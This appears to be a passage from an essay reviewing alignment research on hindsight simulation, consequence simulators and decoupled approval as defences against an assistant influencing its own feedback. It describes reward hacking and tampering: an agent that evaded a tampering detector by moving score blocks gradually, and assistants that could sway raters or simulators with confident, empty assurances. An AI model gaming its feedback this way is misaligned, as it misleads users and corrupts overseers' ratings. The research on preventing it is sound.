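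Liang and colleagues attribute this failure to *partial hindsight*, in which the customer learns only about the product she bought. They also trained Llama-2-7B with *oracle hindsight*, which gives customers the full set of information. Waiting for the real outcome can't provide this. In a follow-up survey, the café investor can report only what happened after she invested, whereas a simulation could also show her how the year would have gone if she had kept her savings. To correct excessive caution, a company would also have to simulate the purchase for customers who bought nothing.

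Looking up the features of an unsold dishwasher is easy, however, because the experiment has a complete product table. The conference version, *RLHS* (2026), also reports better results with hindsight for restaurant recommendations and online courses, but those settings work the same way. Each restaurant or course has eight attributes, which the listing marks as present, absent or unspecified. None of these settings requires predicting something like whether a friendship will survive.

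### How reliable a simulator has to be

The researchers' best response to doubts about the simulator is an experiment in which they replaced the 70-billion-parameter model with the assistant's own, much smaller one. With PPO, true utility was 0.12 for the smaller simulator, compared with 0.18 for the larger one and −0.71 for ordinary training. The smaller model predicted outcomes less accurately, but most of the benefit remained.

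In a shop, the simulator only had to determine whether a listed product met a stated requirement, so it is less worrying that it might share weights with the assistant. But where outcomes depend on general knowledge, the two could make the same error. If both predict that a useless supplement cures insomnia, the assistant recommends it, the simulator shows the user sleeping well, and the rater approves. Keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt doesn't help, because both models had the error before the conversation began.

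Liang and colleagues also compared the simulated customers with people by asking 30 participants to judge each of ten scenarios. The majority chose the same shop as the simulated customer every time, and the simulated customers' actions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 69%. Counting only the majority's choice also leaves out any participants who chose differently, and the experiments with easily swayed users suggest that a minority can matter a lot.

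Errors grow as a simulation runs longer. If each step of a story has a 95% chance of being realistic, a 20-step story has only a 36% chance of being realistic throughout. *Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation* (2026) found that all the existing methods it tested for simulating group behavior got worse as the simulation ran past its usual length. Prompting a language model directly gave a KL divergence of 1.83 from the real pattern, while the paper's own method, which tracks how people's states change, reduced it to 0.31. Better design can therefore slow the growth of errors considerably, but predicting a crowd is easier in one respect than predicting a person, because individual errors partly cancel out.

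Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may miss the consequences of complicated, multi-stage decisions. Because the same outcome can suit one user and not another, they also suggest building simulations around each person's preferences and tolerance for risk. They expect the method to improve as models improve, because a more capable simulator, even one not aligned with human values, gives raters a more realistic outcome. That is plausible, but a more capable assistant will also be better at finding responses that the simulator still overrates.

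### When the simulator has to read the advice

The independence argument works in a shop because the company can tell the simulator which television the customer bought without showing it the conversation. Investing in a café is similar. But if a user asks how to apologise to her sister, the outcome depends on the wording of the apology. The simulator has to read what the assistant wrote to predict the sister's reaction, so the assistant's words can influence the forecast.

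In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept this dependence. In their method, a language model reads a question and the assistant's answer, then generates chains of events that could follow over days, months and years. It labels each event's likelihood and severity, identifies the groups most affected, and describes their concerns. The assistant uses this feedback to revise its answer, and the researchers can train the assistant to prefer the revised version.

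This helped even when GPT-4o-mini played both the assistant and the simulator. The revised answers beat the best of several ordinary responses in 99% of comparisons on one safety test, 62% on another and 52% on a third, where they lost 39%. Sun and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't need good values, because it only predicts events. But an assistant trained for long enough on such feedback could learn to write answers that make the simulator predict good events, for example by confidently describing safeguards that nobody will put in place.

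A company could reduce the risk by having a separate model list the user's actions, without the assistant's reasons or promises, and giving the simulator only that list. For the apology, the list would include the message she sent but not the assistant's assurance that her sister would forgive her. The assistant would still have some influence, since it wrote the message.

### Decoupled approval

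*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an older method that also tries to stop an assistant from influencing its own score. The paper starts with the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied she is and might learn to make her easier to please. To prevent this, the policy chooses two actions independently at each step. The agent carries out one, and the supervisor rates the other, called the query. Training adjusts the policy using only the query's rating.

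Suppose an agent can either help or tamper, and currently does each half the time. Helping deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but carrying out the tampering adds 5 to the next rating.

| | Average rating of helping | Average rating of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training rates the action carried out | 1 | 5 |
| Decoupled approval rates an independent query | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Decoupled approval, if tampering raises only ratings of tampering | 1 | 2.5 |

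In the second row, tampering adds an average of 2.5 to both ratings, so the increase cancels out and helping is rated higher. Similarly, when a rater chooses between two responses, the rater's general generosity cancels out. Uesato and colleagues prove that the cancellation is exact, on average, if tampering adds the same amount to every rating.

The method was tested in a three-dimensional game in which an agent collects apples. The game stores the agent's score as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push.

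| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary learning with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning from a score that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The penalty failed because the agent learned to evade the detector by moving each block a little at a time. Most of the improvement came from approval, which scores each action on its own, so the agent has no incentive to seek out the blocks. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the level of an agent that couldn't benefit from tampering. The approval came from a network that had already learned the game from true scores, so the supervisor was far better informed than a typical user.

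The last row of the two-action table applies to advice. Uesato and colleagues call such actions *self-aggrandizing* and concede that their proof doesn't cover them. Decoupling removes the advantage of putting a user in a generous mood, which raises all her ratings, but not the advantage of convincing her the café is safe, which raises her ratings of answers that say so. The researchers suggest that the method may still work if the agent rarely takes such actions. In the example, tampering gets the higher rating only if the agent already tampers more than 20% of the time.

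Decoupled approval also requires the supervisor to predict consequences, and the proof assumes that she predicts them well. MONA also depends on good predictions, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their agent still has an incentive to make a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. They suggest that a company could put substantial resources into the forecast, for example by using prediction markets or an entire research project. With hindsight simulation, the rater doesn't have to predict the outcome, but she still reads the conversation before judging it, so an assistant's charm may still improve its rating.

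The methods could therefore complement each other. One person could talk to the assistant and decide what to do, a simulator could predict the result from her decision, and a different person who never saw the conversation could rate that result. The assistant could still influence the decision, as intended, but it would have no direct way to influence the rater.

### Comparing signals on the same model

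RLHS also compares two feedback signals in a controlled way. A choice between shops is a *pairwise preference* when made before the customer sees the simulated outcome, and *simulated hindsight* when made afterwards. The models, simulated customers and training algorithms were the same, and only the information available to the customer changed. The experiment at Chai also compared reward models, but by retention rather than by whether users were better off.

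Because the utility of every purchase in the simulated shop is known, a researcher could also use it to compare more feedback signals. They could train copies of one assistant on different signals, such as thumbs ratings, the number of messages before a decision, whether the customer returns to the same shop, and a question asked after delivery, then compare the utility of the purchases. For a fair comparison, each copy would need the same amount of optimisation and a realistic amount of feedback, so the delayed question might get a hundredth as many answers as the thumbs rating. The result for return visits would depend heavily on how the researcher programmed simulated customers to choose their next shop. If customers always went back to the shop with the most suitable purchases, return visits would do well as a signal because of that rule.
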